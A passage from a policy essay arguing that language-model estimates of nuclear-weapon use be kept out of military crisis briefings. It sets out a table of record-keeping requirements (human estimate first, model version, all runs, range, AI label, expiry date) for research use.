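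No published standard contains this exclusion. It is an inference from the missing evidence, the instability of the numbers and the harm a wrong estimate can do. The closest official text is the Pentagon's accreditation rule, which would have a similar effect if officials applied it strictly to language models.

There are reasonable objections to excluding only the tool's estimates. The Carnegie Endowment researchers think estimates of nuclear use can help leaders in a crisis, as one input among many. Human estimates can't be checked against outcomes either, so the exclusion may seem unfair. But leaders will have human estimates anyway and can cross-examine the people who made them, and nobody has shown that the tool's estimate adds anything.

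A stronger objection is that a permanent ban would exclude even a tool that forecast better than people. The headquarters should therefore let developers apply, with evidence, for an exception limited to one stated purpose. For example, a tool with a long record of forecasting clashes at sea could qualify for that use, but not for forecasting what follows a clash.

Research, teaching and long-range risk assessment could continue, provided every figure has a record. The table shows what the analyst would write for the Taiwan question and where each requirement comes from.

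| Item | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human estimate, made first | 0.5%, with reasons, before she opens the tool | Inference from research on anchoring |
| Exact question | "Will any country detonate a nuclear weapon in this crisis within 30 days?" | Published: PHIA and Directive 203 |
| Model version and prompt | Name, release, settings and full wording | Published for military models; applying it to chatbots is an inference |
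| Sources and their dates | All the articles, up to Monday | Published: Directive 203 and the Department of Defense |
| Forecasts among the sources | One article that quotes an expert's 3% | Inference from the risk of borrowed estimates |
| All runs | Thirty in English and thirty in Chinese | Inference from tests of stability |
| Range | 0.5% to 5% across runs, with wider real uncertainty | Carnegie's advice |
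| Confidence and reasons | Low, because there are too few comparable cases | Published: Directive 203 and PHIA |
| AI label | "AI-generated, research only" | The AI notice is published (Directive 505); "research only" is an inference |
| Expiry date | Seven days, or sooner if the model or the crisis changes | Inference |

The analyst makes her own estimate first so that the tool's figure can't influence it. A gap between the two may lead her to an article she missed or a question the tool misread. She shouldn't simply average them, because that would let the tool's figure influence the result without evidence that the tool is reliable.

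The record takes time to produce, but it would delay only research, which can usually wait a day, because the restriction already keeps these figures out of crisis products. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that usefulness to the decision-maker deserves more prominence than Directive 203 gives it. The article counts late analysis as useless, but it also counts inaccurate analysis as useless, and a quick estimate of 3% could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

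The expiry date is there so that a planner who finds the 3% figure in a folder two years later sees at once that it concerned a different crisis and came from a model nobody runs any more. Whoever is preparing a briefing should delete the figure if it has no record attached. These rules would not stop a commander from asking a chatbot on her own phone, so a headquarters would also have to teach its senior officers why the number is missing from their briefings.
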